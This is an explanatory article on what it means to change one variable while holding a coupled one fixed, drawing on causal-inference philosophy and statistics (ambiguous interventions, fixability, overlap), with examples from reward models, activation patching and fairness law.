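# Changing one variable while holding a coupled one fixed, in interpretability, reward modelling and fairness

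## What does it mean to change one thing and hold another fixed?

Scientists often test whether a factor matters by comparing two situations that differ only in that factor. For example, a gardener might give fertiliser to one of two identical seedlings and otherwise treat them alike. Many claims about artificial intelligence (AI) systems rest on the same idea, but they concern *coupled variables*, which rarely or never vary independently of each other. A situation in which one changes and the other stays fixed seldom or never arises, so it is unclear what the comparison means or how anyone could carry it out.

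A *reward model* is trained on human preferences to score responses, and developers use it to train and evaluate language models. They may want to know whether it would give a higher score to a longer answer of equal quality. Longer answers usually contain more, so length seldom varies without quality varying too.

Researchers make a similar comparison inside neural networks. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer's activity is a list of numbers. In *activation patching*, a researcher replaces part of that activity with activity from another run and observes the output. Researchers who use this method assume that the resulting state is realistic for the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that they often don't test this assumption.

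In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit wrote that the central question in every employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and "everything else had remained the same". Race is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment, and it is correlated with many other things in a person's life.

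In all three comparisons, we change a variable X (length, one feature of the network's state, race), hold other variables Z fixed (quality, the rest of the state, everything else about the employee) and look at an outcome Y (a score, an output, a decision).

### Setting a value and observing it

A *causal model* is a set of variables together with equations that give the value of each effect in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

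- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the gas connection, the igniter and "meat on" are each 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and a steak on the grill, the flame is 3 and the steak comes out well done.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. To set the flame to low, one strikes out the equation for the flame, writes "flame = 1" in its place and leaves the other equations alone. The steak is now rare. The knob still stands at high, because a change spreads only from causes to their effects. (A cook could do this physically by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match.)

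A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, a steak was well done, but if the flame had been low, it would have been rare. Here, we intervene on the flame directly and leave the knob at high. A *backtracking counterfactual* instead changes the starting conditions and leaves all the causal laws unchanged, so the flame is low because the cook turned the knob down. The steak is rare in both cases.

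Interventions matter because setting a variable to a value is different from observing that value. A barometer needle falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Seeing the needle fall is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing it down with a finger is not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) to mean that an intervention has set X to x. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general rule that if X and Y are effects of a common cause and X does not cause Y, then P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y).

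An intervention can also produce a combination of values that never occurs in ordinary use. The grill, for example, normally never has a low flame when the gas level is high and the igniter is pressed. The intervention produced this combination by removing the mechanism that had prevented it. The *support* of a set of variables is the set of value combinations that actually occur, and a combination outside it is *off-support*. Papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, call such combinations "off-manifold" or "divergent".

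An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a study or method sets out to measure. Studies that seem to share a topic can have different estimands. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher may ask whether some internal activity predicts refusal, which is a question about association. They may ask whether replacing that activity changes how often the model refuses, which requires an intervention. Or they may ask whether the model would have refused a particular prompt that it actually complied with, had the activity been different, which requires a counterfactual. Evidence that answers an earlier question in this sequence does not establish the answer to a later one.

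An estimand can also be a formula. *Null importance* (2026) defines the causal relevance of an input as the largest divergence between the distributions of Y that any two settings of that input produce. If the relevance is zero, no intervention on the input changes the distribution of Y. An input can have zero causal relevance and still predict Y very well, as the barometer needle predicts the storm.

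### Total and direct effects

The remaining definitions need only one diagram, which has three points: an applicant's sex, the department the applicant chooses and the admission decision. Arrows run from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) takes this diagram from Pearl's discussion of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place, and it vanished within departments.

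The *total effect* of sex on admission is the change that an intervention on sex causes along all paths. The *direct effect* is the part that remains when we hold department, the intermediate variable, fixed. For example, suppose mathematics admits 60% of its applicants and history admits 20%, regardless of sex, and three quarters of the men but only one quarter of the women apply to mathematics, while the rest apply to history. Then 50% of the men and 30% of the women are admitted. If the diagram is right and no other factors are involved, the total effect is 20 percentage points and the direct effect is zero.

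We can hold the department fixed in more than one way. For the *controlled* direct effect, we send every applicant to the same department and then change the sex on the form. For the *natural* direct effect, we leave each applicant in the department they chose and change only the sex on the form. The two effects agree in the invented example, but they differ if some departments favour men and others do not.

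To estimate a direct effect from records, one compares men and women who applied to the same department. That requires *overlap* (also called positivity), which means that every value of the variable of interest must occur at every value of the variables held fixed. If no woman ever applied to the physics department, the records contain no admission rate for women there. In the Seventh Circuit's illustration of discrimination, an employer keeps black workers who rank in the top quarter of the staff and white workers who rank in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses the job while white workers of similar rank stay. They are easy to compare because there is overlap at that rank, with people of both races holding it.

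### Four kinds of coupling

Why two variables move together determines what it would take to separate them.

The mildest kind of coupling is correlation with some exceptions. People who carry umbrellas tend to wear raincoats, since rain prompts both, but some people do only one. Those exceptions let us compare cases that differ in one variable but not the other. Without them, even sophisticated methods fail. Joshi and colleagues note that if the sentiment and topic of texts always change together, a method that learns concepts from such changes will not recover either one separately.

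In other cases one variable causes the other, as the gas knob controls the flame. A mechanism couples them, and in principle another mechanism can replace it, so one can turn the knob while holding the flame fixed by other means. This measures the knob's direct effect on the steak instead of its total effect. In this grill the direct effect is zero, while the total effect is the difference between a rare steak and a well-done one.

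A *constraint* is a relation that is true by logic, arithmetic or definition, so no intervention can break it. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give the example of the hours a person spends in a day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The four numbers add up to 24, so nobody can work an extra hour without taking time from at least one of the other three. One can study the health effect of working instead of sleeping, or of working instead of exercising, but extra work by itself has no well-defined effect. The instruction to "work one hour more" is an *ambiguous intervention* because people can carry it out in several ways, with different effects.

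Ordinary causal models cannot represent constraints between variables, because they allow interventions on all variables at once, including settings that contradict each other. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) give an example with temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, where a patient suffers heatstroke at 40°C or more. Suppose one sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104 on a day of 35°C. The model then has no solution, because 104°F is 40°C but the Celsius variable's usual cause still sets it to 35. They add an operation that first disconnects the Celsius variable from its cause, so that it can change to 40 and the patient has heatstroke. The same problem arises with wholes and their parts, such as total cholesterol and the several kinds that add up to it, and with a gas described by both its temperature and the speeds of its molecules.

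The last kind of coupling is *constitutive*, meaning that one variable is part of what the other is. Departments and students are part of what makes something a university; they don't cause it to exist in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism as an example. Attending Mass and accepting papal infallibility help to make Catholicism the religion it is, even though a particular Catholic may skip Mass or reject the doctrine. If every Catholic gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, a standard causal model would treat "Catholic" as the same variable, with its other effects unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find that implausible. They also argue that social facts constitute sex and race in a similar way, a claim that is much more contested than the example about Catholicism.

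Identifying which kind of coupling is present requires knowing what the variables stand for, because the data can look the same in each case. Umbrellas and raincoats, knobs and flames, and Catholics and Mass attendance can all appear in a table as a strong correlation with a few exceptions.

### Intervening on the world and on a computer model

So far an intervention has been a change to an equation, but testing a causal model also requires acting on a real system and deciding which action counts as the intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5 but also fixes A at 1. Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well, and she accepts only an action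 that yields the result she predicted. By that standard no experiment could prove her wrong, so they must decide which actions count as setting B on grounds other than the predicted result.

In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, the philosopher Zili Dong adopts three conditions for an ideal intervention on X to study its effect on Y. The intervention must cut X off from its usual causes, affect Y only through X, and share no causes with Y. Real actions often fail to meet these conditions. For example, a diet that reduces obesity may also affect health in other ways. Many combinations are also impossible to produce. Nobody can give an adult a different childhood and keep the rest of that person's life as it was.

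It is much easier to intervene on a computer model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the true features of an object from the inputs a user enters into an algorithm. The two normally match, but the user can enter any value. Doing so makes that input independent of the object's true feature, leaves the other inputs unchanged and affects the output only through the program. The conditions for an ideal intervention therefore hold almost automatically, and the user needs no theory of how the features influence each other in the world.

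Their simplest example is a program that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. The two inputs are always equal in the data, but a user can still enter (1, 0). The program then returns 1, just as it does for (1, 1), so the second input has no effect. A program that returns the second input would give the same outputs on all the data, but it would return 0 for (1, 0). Testing a program on (1, 0) therefore shows which input determines its output, which no record of its ordinary use would show.

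Whether that fact is relevant depends on what the user wanted to know. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), most applications of explainable AI aim to explain the model itself, and interventions on the inputs suit that aim. Such interventions suit other aims less well. A program with separate inputs for weight in pounds and weight in kilograms will return an output for 100 pounds and 80 kilograms, though no one can weigh both. That output shows only how the program combines the two numbers. Similarly, changing the entry for race in a hiring program tests how the program uses that entry, but being of a different race may mean much more than having a different entry.

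Some variables can't be set directly, even in a computer. A reward model reads text, so a tester can lengthen an answer only by adding particular words, and the choice of words may also affect the score. A researcher can directly overwrite any number in a network's internal activity, but this may create an off-support state, one that doesn't occur in normal operation, and later layers may respond to it in ways they otherwise never would. Grant and colleagues find that common methods of intervention often produce such states, and argue that the harm this does depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

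### Three questions for every case

The effect of changing one variable while holding others fixed may not be defined. For example, the effect on health of working an extra hour, with time spent on sleep, exercise and everything else unchanged, is undefined because the extra hour has to come from one of those activities. Better data would not help.

Dong distinguishes whether an effect is well defined from whether anyone can find out what it is. As an example, Dong supposes that sex has a well-defined direct effect on the choice of a college major, with sex bias held fixed. All the available data come from societies in which sex bias is constantly present, so Dong doubts that researchers could adjust for it fully.

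A correct measurement may not answer the question that was asked. Joshi and colleagues describe researchers who show that they can read a concept off a network's activity, and then conclude that they can control the network's behaviour through it. The measurement may be flawless, but the claim concerns a different estimand. The two-input program raises the same problem. If its inputs record two symptoms that always occur together, the effect of the second input is easy to compute, but it doesn't tell a doctor whether the second symptom is dangerous.

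## When is such an intervention well defined?

Changing total cholesterol is the standard example of an ambiguous intervention. Blood carries cholesterol mainly as low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. The total is roughly their sum, so a diet can raise it by raising either one. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount experiments in which researchers assigned patients to diets meant to raise or lower the total. A higher total reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others.

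Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show how this can happen with invented figures:

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| low | high | medium | 10% |
| high | low | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

Suppose a person with low total cholesterol has a 40% risk. Raising the total to medium through HDL lowers the risk to 10%, while raising it through LDL increases the risk to 80%. The instruction "set the total to medium" allows either change, so it doesn't determine the risk.

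We can't tell from records of untreated people how setting total cholesterol to medium would affect heart disease. In the example, 40% of people have high LDL and 20% have high HDL, independently of each other, so most people with a medium total have high LDL, and 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease. An intervention would reproduce that figure only if it happened to create the same mix of people with high LDL and people with high HDL.

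Intervening on total cholesterol is ambiguous because it doesn't fix the levels of LDL and HDL, which affect heart disease. The ambiguity doesn't matter when every mix of LDL and HDL that gives the same total has the same effect. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10% at a low total, 30% at a medium total and 80% at a high one, whatever the mix. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease. But an intervention can be well defined for one outcome and ambiguous for another. Suppose HDL also causes another illness, which 90% of people with high HDL have and 20% of people with low HDL have. Because a medium total can occur with either high or low HDL, setting the total to medium could make the risk of that illness either 90% or 20%.

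A researcher who didn't know about HDL and LDL could easily miss the problem. A randomised trial of one diet might give a figure of 10%, and nothing in it would show that another diet with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given 80%. Spirtes and Scheines say that giving such an answer without a warning is misleading. They suggest reporting the whole range of possible effects, weighting the possibilities by how probable they seemed beforehand, or answering "can't tell".

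Other measurements can sometimes reveal the ambiguity. In the example, the second illness is a sign of high HDL. With the risks in the table, 36% of people with a medium total and the second illness have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without the second illness, so the total evidently leaves out something that matters. In the version where only the total matters, both figures are 30%. Only a researcher who has measured the second illness can make this comparison.

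Some summary variables cause no such trouble. To predict what happens when we heat a gas, we could calculate the temperature and pressure from the new motion of every molecule, or we could reason about temperature and pressure directly. Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model consistent with a detailed one when both methods give the same predictions for every intervention under study. A model with only total cholesterol and heart disease fails this test, because two diets with the same effect on total cholesterol can have opposite effects on heart disease.

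### Deciding which variable gives way

If we try to remove the ambiguity by putting total cholesterol and its parts into the same standard causal model, the model will allow interventions that no drug or diet could carry out. For example, we could set LDL to 120 milligrams per decilitre, HDL to 70 and the total to 180 at once, even though 120 and 70 add up to 190.

Beckers and colleagues avoid this by adding constraints to the model and discarding any solution that breaks them. Their temperature example showed why constraints alone are not enough. While the weather holds the Celsius variable at 35, setting Fahrenheit to 104 leaves the model without a solution. Any statement about what would happen in all its solutions is then trivially true, including both "the patient has heatstroke" and "the patient does not". Setting Celsius to 40 still leaves a solution, because it replaces the equation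 that tied Celsius to the weather, and Fahrenheit has no causal equation of its own that could conflict with the new value. To set Fahrenheit, we must first disconnect Celsius by deleting its equation without assigning it a value.

Disconnecting Celsius gives a single answer because each Fahrenheit temperature matches exactly one Celsius temperature. Cholesterol is different. Suppose a patient has an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 70, and we want to raise the total from 190 to 200. If we disconnect only LDL, it rises to 130 and HDL stays at 70. If we disconnect only HDL, it rises to 80 and LDL stays at 120. If we disconnect both, any pair of values that adds up to 200 is a solution, and the intervention is ambiguous again. (The full model of Beckers and colleagues also includes a third kind of cholesterol, which works in the same way.)

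The instruction becomes precise once we say which other variable is allowed to change. However, as Dong points out, changing a sum while holding one of its two parts fixed means changing the other part. "Raise total cholesterol with HDL fixed" means "raise LDL", so we have made the question about the total precise by replacing it with a question about LDL.

The same thing happens with relations more complicated than sums. We can describe a point on a plane by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, or by its distance and direction from the origin. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), which is 5 units from the origin, and we want to set its horizontal coordinate to 4. If we hold the vertical coordinate fixed, the point moves to (4, 4). If we hold the direction fixed, it moves to about (4, 5.3). If we hold the distance fixed, it moves to (4, 3). "Change the horizontal coordinate and nothing else"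 is therefore not well defined until we say which other quantity to hold fixed.

### Ideal interventions on variables that move together

Dong adopts the conditions for an ideal intervention that the philosopher James Woodward sets out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In brief, the intervention must cut X off from its usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be statistically independent of any cause of Y that bypasses X.

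Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* uses wine and heart disease to show why these conditions matter. Wealth may affect both, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that wine affects the heart. Randomly assigning people to drink wine or not breaks the link between wealth and wine. But the experiment still couldn't isolate the effect of wine if the wine always came with a rich meal, which could itself affect the heart.

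Woodward then says that X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold all the other variables in the model at some fixed values. Whether X is a direct cause therefore depends on which variables the model includes. If X affects Y only through a third variable, X is a direct cause in a model that omits that variable and an indirect cause in a model that includes it.

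An intervention that nobody could carry out can still count as "possible", and be well defined, if a good theory gives its result. Woodward counts the Moon's gravity as a cause of the tides, though nobody can move the Moon, and any physical means of moving it might disturb the tides in other ways. Dong accepts this because we can use Newton's mechanics to calculate what the tides would be like if the Moon were twice as far away.

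Holding all the other variables fixed is demanding when variables are coupled, so philosophers often add a condition called *independent fixability*. It must be possible, at least in principle, to set the variables in a model to any combination of the values each can take, using interventions that don't depend on one another. LDL, HDL and their total fail this condition, since an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 70 cannot occur with a total of 180.

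Friend (2021), in *Intervening on time derivatives*, tests these ideas on velocity and position. A car approaches a speed gun, which measures its velocity from the change in frequency of a reflected radio wave. A second device divides the car's speed by its remaining distance and reports a threat if the result is too high. Velocity affects both devices, but position affects only the second. We would like to show this by experiment, but a car's position is its starting point plus all its movement since, so a driver who presses harder on the accelerator changes both the car's velocity and where it is when the second device takes its reading.

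The driver can compensate by starting further back. A car that travels at 20 metres per second for 5 seconds ends up 100 metres from its starting point. A car that travels at 30 metres per second and starts 50 metres further back reaches the same place at the same moment. The two readings then differ only because of the car's velocity. (The cars share a position only for an instant, because cars with different velocities must be in different places just before and just after.)

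This experiment breaks Woodward's conditions, although it looks sound. The driver chose the starting point to suit the speed, so the two interventions depend on each other. Pressing the accelerator also influences the second device through both velocity and position, even though the new starting point cancels the influence through position. Interpreted strictly, the conditions allow no intervention that could show that velocity affects the reading.

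Never including velocity and position in the same model does not solve the problem. Pressing the accelerator then counts as an intervention on position too, and because it changes the speed gun's reading, position is wrongly classed as a cause of that reading. The same mistake occurs if both variables are in the model but position is not required to stay fixed. Friend also rejects the idea that the starting point might happen to offset the change in speed, since an experimenter who relies on luck has not controlled anything.

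Friend proposes dropping the requirement that interventions be independent. They may depend on one another as long as the variable under test is the only one of their targets that changes. Medical researchers already work this way. To inject a premature baby with vitamin E, someone has to open the incubator, which lowers the oxygen level and the air pressure. A colleague can raise both in the room at the same moment. Coordinating the two actions improves the test by keeping the baby's oxygen and air pressure steady.

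This suggests a weaker condition, which Friend calls *respective fixability*: every combination of values must be achievable through some set of interventions, coordinated or not. Velocity and position at a given moment satisfy it. LDL, HDL and their total do not, because no coordination of interventions can produce an LDL of 120, an HDL of 70 and a total of 180. The weaker condition is more useful for coupled variables because it distinguishes combinations that require coordinated interventions from impossible ones.

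### Which variables can be causes?

Some researchers would restrict causal claims much further. The statistician Paul Holland held that causes are only things that "could, in principle, be treatments in experiments", a view often summed up as "no causation without manipulation". According to Dong, Holland distinguishes treatments, such as drugs and diets, from attributes, such as obesity and race. An experimenter can specify a drug without mentioning the patient. An attribute is part of the person, and nobody can change it without changing other things about them.

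The rule has practical appeal because random assignment to a treatment comes close to an ideal intervention, but it excludes too much. Scientists routinely study the effects of attributes such as mass, chemical composition and physiological states. Dong argues that many of these attributes have well-defined, measurable effects, even though the available interventions are rarely ideal.

In 2008, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman proposed a less sweeping test, which requires all ways of setting X to a given value to lead to roughly the same distribution of outcomes. Obesity fails this test, in their view, because people who lose weight through exercise will have lower mortality than people who lose the same weight through diet. They concluded that studies meant to guide policy might do better to examine exercise and diet than obesity.

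For both obesity and total cholesterol, two ways of making the same change have different results, but Dong argues that the reasons may be quite different. LDL and HDL are both part of total cholesterol, and raising one has a different effect on the heart from raising the other. But exercise can protect the heart in ways that have nothing to do with weight. The difference between the two weight-loss trials may come entirely from such side effects, in which case it doesn't show whether obesity has a consistent effect of its own.

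Researchers could try to remove the side effects. If they knew how much exercise reduces mortality among people whose weight stays the same, they could subtract that amount. If exercise worked partly through another measured variable, they could adjust for it. Both methods may be impractical with existing data. Excess fat may also cause disease in such varied ways that obesity has no single effect, but that is a question for physiologists, and comparing diet with exercise doesn't answer it.

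Judea Pearl gave a more liberal reply in 2018. On his view, the effect of obesity is what the idealised operation do(obesity = x) produces, where the operation directly changes only obesity. Real diets and exercise programmes carry out that operation imperfectly, so differences between their results are not evidence about the effect itself. Pearl also distinguishes the causal knowledge that policymakers need from the kind that scientists want. A health minister can't set people's weight directly and must choose a programme, while a physiologist may want to know what fat does to the body.

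Pearl's reply works only if the idealised operation has a single result. Setting total cholesterol to medium by do(total = medium) is no clearer than setting it by diet, because the notation doesn't determine what happens to LDL and HDL. Dong shares much of Pearl's view but objects that on this view race is no more problematic than obesity, even though people disagree about what a change of race would involve.

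Dong proposes a test with two parts. An intervention on X is well defined for studying its effect on Y if:

- X has a sufficiently definite effect on Y under ideal interventions that we can at least conceive of; and
- researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have, directly or indirectly, with the resources available to them.

Total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease, though it might have one on some other outcome. Obesity may have a definite effect on mortality. If it does, whether the intervention is well defined depends on whether researchers can separate that effect from the side effects of diet and exercise. The same variable can also have a definite effect in one study but not in another. Two habitats with equal biodiversity may differ in stability because their species interact differently, so biodiversity has no single effect on stability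 across all habitats, though it may have one among habitats with similar interactions.

Dong describes the test as a sketch, and words like "sufficiently" leave a lot to judgement. Researchers may also not know enough about the mechanisms involved to apply it. In the 1950s, a scientist who didn't know about LDL and HDL could only have learned that something was wrong when studies of total cholesterol began to disagree.

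### Which actions count as the intervention?

Even with well-chosen variables, someone has to decide which real action counts as changing only one of them. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows that the answer depends on how we describe the system, because changing one variable in one description can change two in another. Suppose two particles sit on a line at positions 2 and 3. We could instead describe them by C, which is twice the first position plus the second, and D, which is the first position plus twice the second, so C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Setting C to 4 while holding D at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4.

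For particles, we have good reason to prefer the positions, since the particles occupy separate places and we can push one without touching the other. Personality traits, or inflation and national income, don't occupy separate places in this way. Spirtes adds that a drug might change total cholesterol while leaving the difference between LDL and HDL the same. That drug changes two variables if we describe cholesterol by its LDL and HDL levels, but only one if we describe it by their total and difference.

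Jørgensen and colleagues show that such decisions can determine whether a causal model is right. In their simplified cholesterol example, LDL and HDL are independent and have equal variance, and a heart disease score equals twice LDL minus HDL, plus random noise. In the population, each extra unit of total cholesterol goes with an extra half unit on the disease score, on average. A model in which total cholesterol causes the disease therefore predicts that raising the average total by 1 will raise the average score by 0.5. But if a diet raises the total this way, the average score rises by 2 when the increase is all LDL and falls by 1 when it is all HDL.

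A defender of the model could reply, as Sofia did to Omar, that the LDL diet was not a pure intervention, because it changed the disease in another way as well. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is hard to rule out this excuse, which would protect any model that fits the ordinary data. They list four rules for matching actions to interventions, all of which sound reasonable:

- An action with exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
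- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has in mind.
- An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the model's diagram doesn't count as an intervention.

Anyone who adopts all four rules can count an action that changes the data as an intervention only when its results match the model's prediction, so the model is testable only if we give up at least one rule. For example, we could count any action that gives the total its intended distribution as an intervention on the total, even if it has other effects. The LDL diet then refutes the model. Reversing the arrow, so that the disease causes the total, doesn't help, because a different change in LDL refutes that model too. Under this rule, no causal model of the two variables is valid, even though they are correlated.

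Another option is to count only the simplest action that makes the change, but people can disagree about which action is simplest. In another of their examples, a person can stand in any of three places on the left, two of which bring a reward and one a penalty. A model predicts a reward two times out of three for "going left". That is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three places at random, but wrong if it is to take the shortest walk, which always leads to the penalty.

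In the dispute about obesity, blaming a failed prediction on the side effects of exercise is the same defence that protects the cholesterol model from every experiment. It is fair only if there is separate evidence for those side effects, such as a study in which people exercised without losing weight and still lived longer.

Artificial neural networks are an unusual case. Jørgensen and colleagues note that what it means to set the activity of a single artificial neuron seems unambiguous, because engineers built the network as a set of equations linking such neurons. Interventions on broader properties are still ambiguous. For example, developers could try to make a language model more honest by training it on human ratings of its answers, or by training it to follow written principles. No agreed standard settles whether these are two ways of carrying out the same intervention or two different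 interventions.

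## What can data say about a combination that never occurs?

An effect can be well defined even if no record shows how large it is. Suppose a hospital prescribes two drugs, A and B, for high blood pressure, and its doctors always raise and lower the two doses together. A doctor could give one drug without the other, so each drug can have a definite effect of its own. But if no doctor has ever done so, the hospital's records can't show that effect. A computer program, by contrast, returns an output for any combination of inputs.

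### Separating two drugs by regression

Suppose each unit of A lowers blood pressure by *a* points and each unit of B lowers it by *b* points, apart from random noise. Linear regression estimates *a* and *b* by finding the values that best fit the records. The variance of an estimate measures how much it would vary between samples of patients. If the doses have correlation *r*, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be with uncorrelated doses. The variance of the estimated sum *a* + *b*, the effect of one more unit of both drugs, depends on *r* quite differently. The table shows both variances relative to their values at zero correlation, for doses with equal variance.

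| Correlation | Variance for *a* or *b* alone | Variance for *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | no unique estimate | 0.50 |

Only patients whose two doses differ help separate the drugs' effects. At a correlation of 0.9, the dose of B accounts for 81% of the variance in the dose of A, which leaves 19% for estimating A's separate effect. At 0.99 it leaves about 2%, so the hospital would need about 50 times as many patients to estimate *a* as precisely as with uncorrelated doses.

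When every patient takes equal doses of the two drugs, the correlation is 1 and the regression can estimate only the sum *a* + *b*, however many patients we add. If blood pressure falls by 3 points when both doses rise by one unit, the records fit *a* = 3 and *b* = 0 as well as they fit *a* = 0 and *b* = 3. They also fit *a* = 5 and *b* = −2 equally well, which would mean that drug B raises blood pressure.

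Software may still report a separate figure for each drug. A program that drops B as redundant gives A the full 3 points, while one that keeps coefficients small gives each drug about 1.5. These splits come from each program's rule for choosing among equally good fits.

The problem is harder to notice when one dose determines the other along a curve. Suppose the hospital pairs 0, 1 and 2 units of A with 0, 1 and 4 units of B, and blood pressure falls by 0, 3 and 8 points on average. Linear regression now has a unique best fit, with 2 points per unit of A and 1 point per unit of B, and with enough patients the margin of error is tiny. But the average falls would be the same if B had no effect and *x* units of A lowered blood pressure by 2*x* + *x*² points. The regression finds an effect of B only because it assumes that the effect of A follows a straight line. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026),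 in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, warn that more flexible methods don't solve this, because they can't create information where there is little data.

### The overlap condition

These records break the overlap condition. To state it formally for a treatment that people either receive (X = 1) or don't (X = 0), let *e*(*z*) be the probability that a person with Z = *z* receives it, where Z stands for everything we hold fixed. Overlap requires

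0 < *e*(*z*) < 1 for every *z* that occurs.

If overlap holds and Z includes all common causes of treatment and outcome, the average effect of the treatment is the average, over the values of *z* in the population, of

E[Y | X = 1, Z = *z*] − E[Y | X = 0, Z = *z*],

where E[Y | …] is the mean outcome in a group. If *e*(*z*) is 0 for some *z*, nobody in that group received the treatment, so the first mean doesn't exist. When X has many possible values, as a dose does, each value under study must be possible at every *z*.

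Treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1 also make estimates less precise. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, explain that the lowest achievable variance contains the terms 1/*e*(*z*) and 1/(1 − *e*(*z*)). For example, if the treatment has the same effect on everyone and outcomes are equally variable in both groups, a study that gives each person a 1% chance of treatment needs about 25 times as many people for the same precision as one that gives each a 50% chance. Many methods therefore require *strict overlap*, which keeps *e*(*z*) between some fixed number η and 1 − η, such as 10% and 90%.

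A combination may be missing from a sample by chance, or because it cannot occur. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call the absence of these two problems stochastic and deterministic positivity, respectively. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy. A larger sample can supply combinations that were missing by chance, but even an infinite sample would not include a hysterectomy for these people.

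When there are many possible combinations, some are often missing from the data by chance. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, considers a trial that randomly gives or withholds a treatment at each of ten points in time. All 1,024 possible sequences can occur, but the trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to bring the chance of missing at least one sequence below 1%.

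The hospital's rule prevents doctors from giving one of the two drugs without the other, so collecting more of its records won't help. But giving one alone is physically possible, so another hospital's records or an experiment could supply the missing combinations.

### Why holding more variables fixed makes overlap harder

Researchers often hold many variables fixed to avoid missing a common cause of treatment and outcome. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this makes overlap harder to satisfy, because many variables together can predict treatment better than a few can.

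Suppose half of all patients receive a treatment, and we record 100 yes-or-no facts about each patient. Each fact is true of 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones, and within each group the facts are independent of each other. Knowing one fact changes a patient's chance of having been treated from 50% to either 60% or 40%. If we know ten facts and all are true of the patient, the odds of treatment are about 58 to 1. When we hold all 100 facts fixed, only about 6% of patients have a chance of treatment between 10% and 90%. To get strict overlap at that level, we would have to exclude the other 94%.

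D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits how accurately any method can predict who was treated. If every patient's chance of treatment is between 10% and 90%, no method can be more than 90% accurate. In the example, checking whether more than half of the facts are true gives the right answer about 98% of the time.

Overlap also requires treated and untreated people to resemble each other more closely as the number of variables grows. With groups of equal size and 100 uncorrelated variables, the group means can differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations, averaged over the variables. With 10,000 variables, the limit is 0.027. The limits are looser when the variables are strongly correlated, because each one adds little new information. Overlap is also easier to satisfy if treatment depends on only a few of the variables.

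### When the text determines everything

In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) study questions such as whether polite emails get faster replies than rude ones. An email's topic may be related to its tone and also affect how soon someone replies, so a researcher should hold the topic fixed, along with many other features of the text that nobody has listed. Holding the entire text fixed would cover all of these features, but it would also fix the tone. Given its full text, an email's probability of being polite is always 0 or 1, so there are no polite and rude emails with the same text to compare.

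Gui and Veitch solve this by holding less of the text fixed. They suppose that some parts of a text depend only on its tone, some only on other features such as topic, and some on both. They discard the parts that depend only on tone, which restores overlap if the tone can't be predicted with certainty from the remaining parts. They then estimate a form of controlled direct effect, which is the change in the outcome when the tone changes and the remaining parts stay the same.

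Nobody can mark these parts in a real email, so the method works indirectly:

1. A language model learns to predict the outcome for each text twice, once as if the text were polite and once as if it were rude.
2. A second model estimates how likely a text is to be polite, given only these two predictions.
3. A standard formula combines the predictions and probabilities to compare polite and rude texts.

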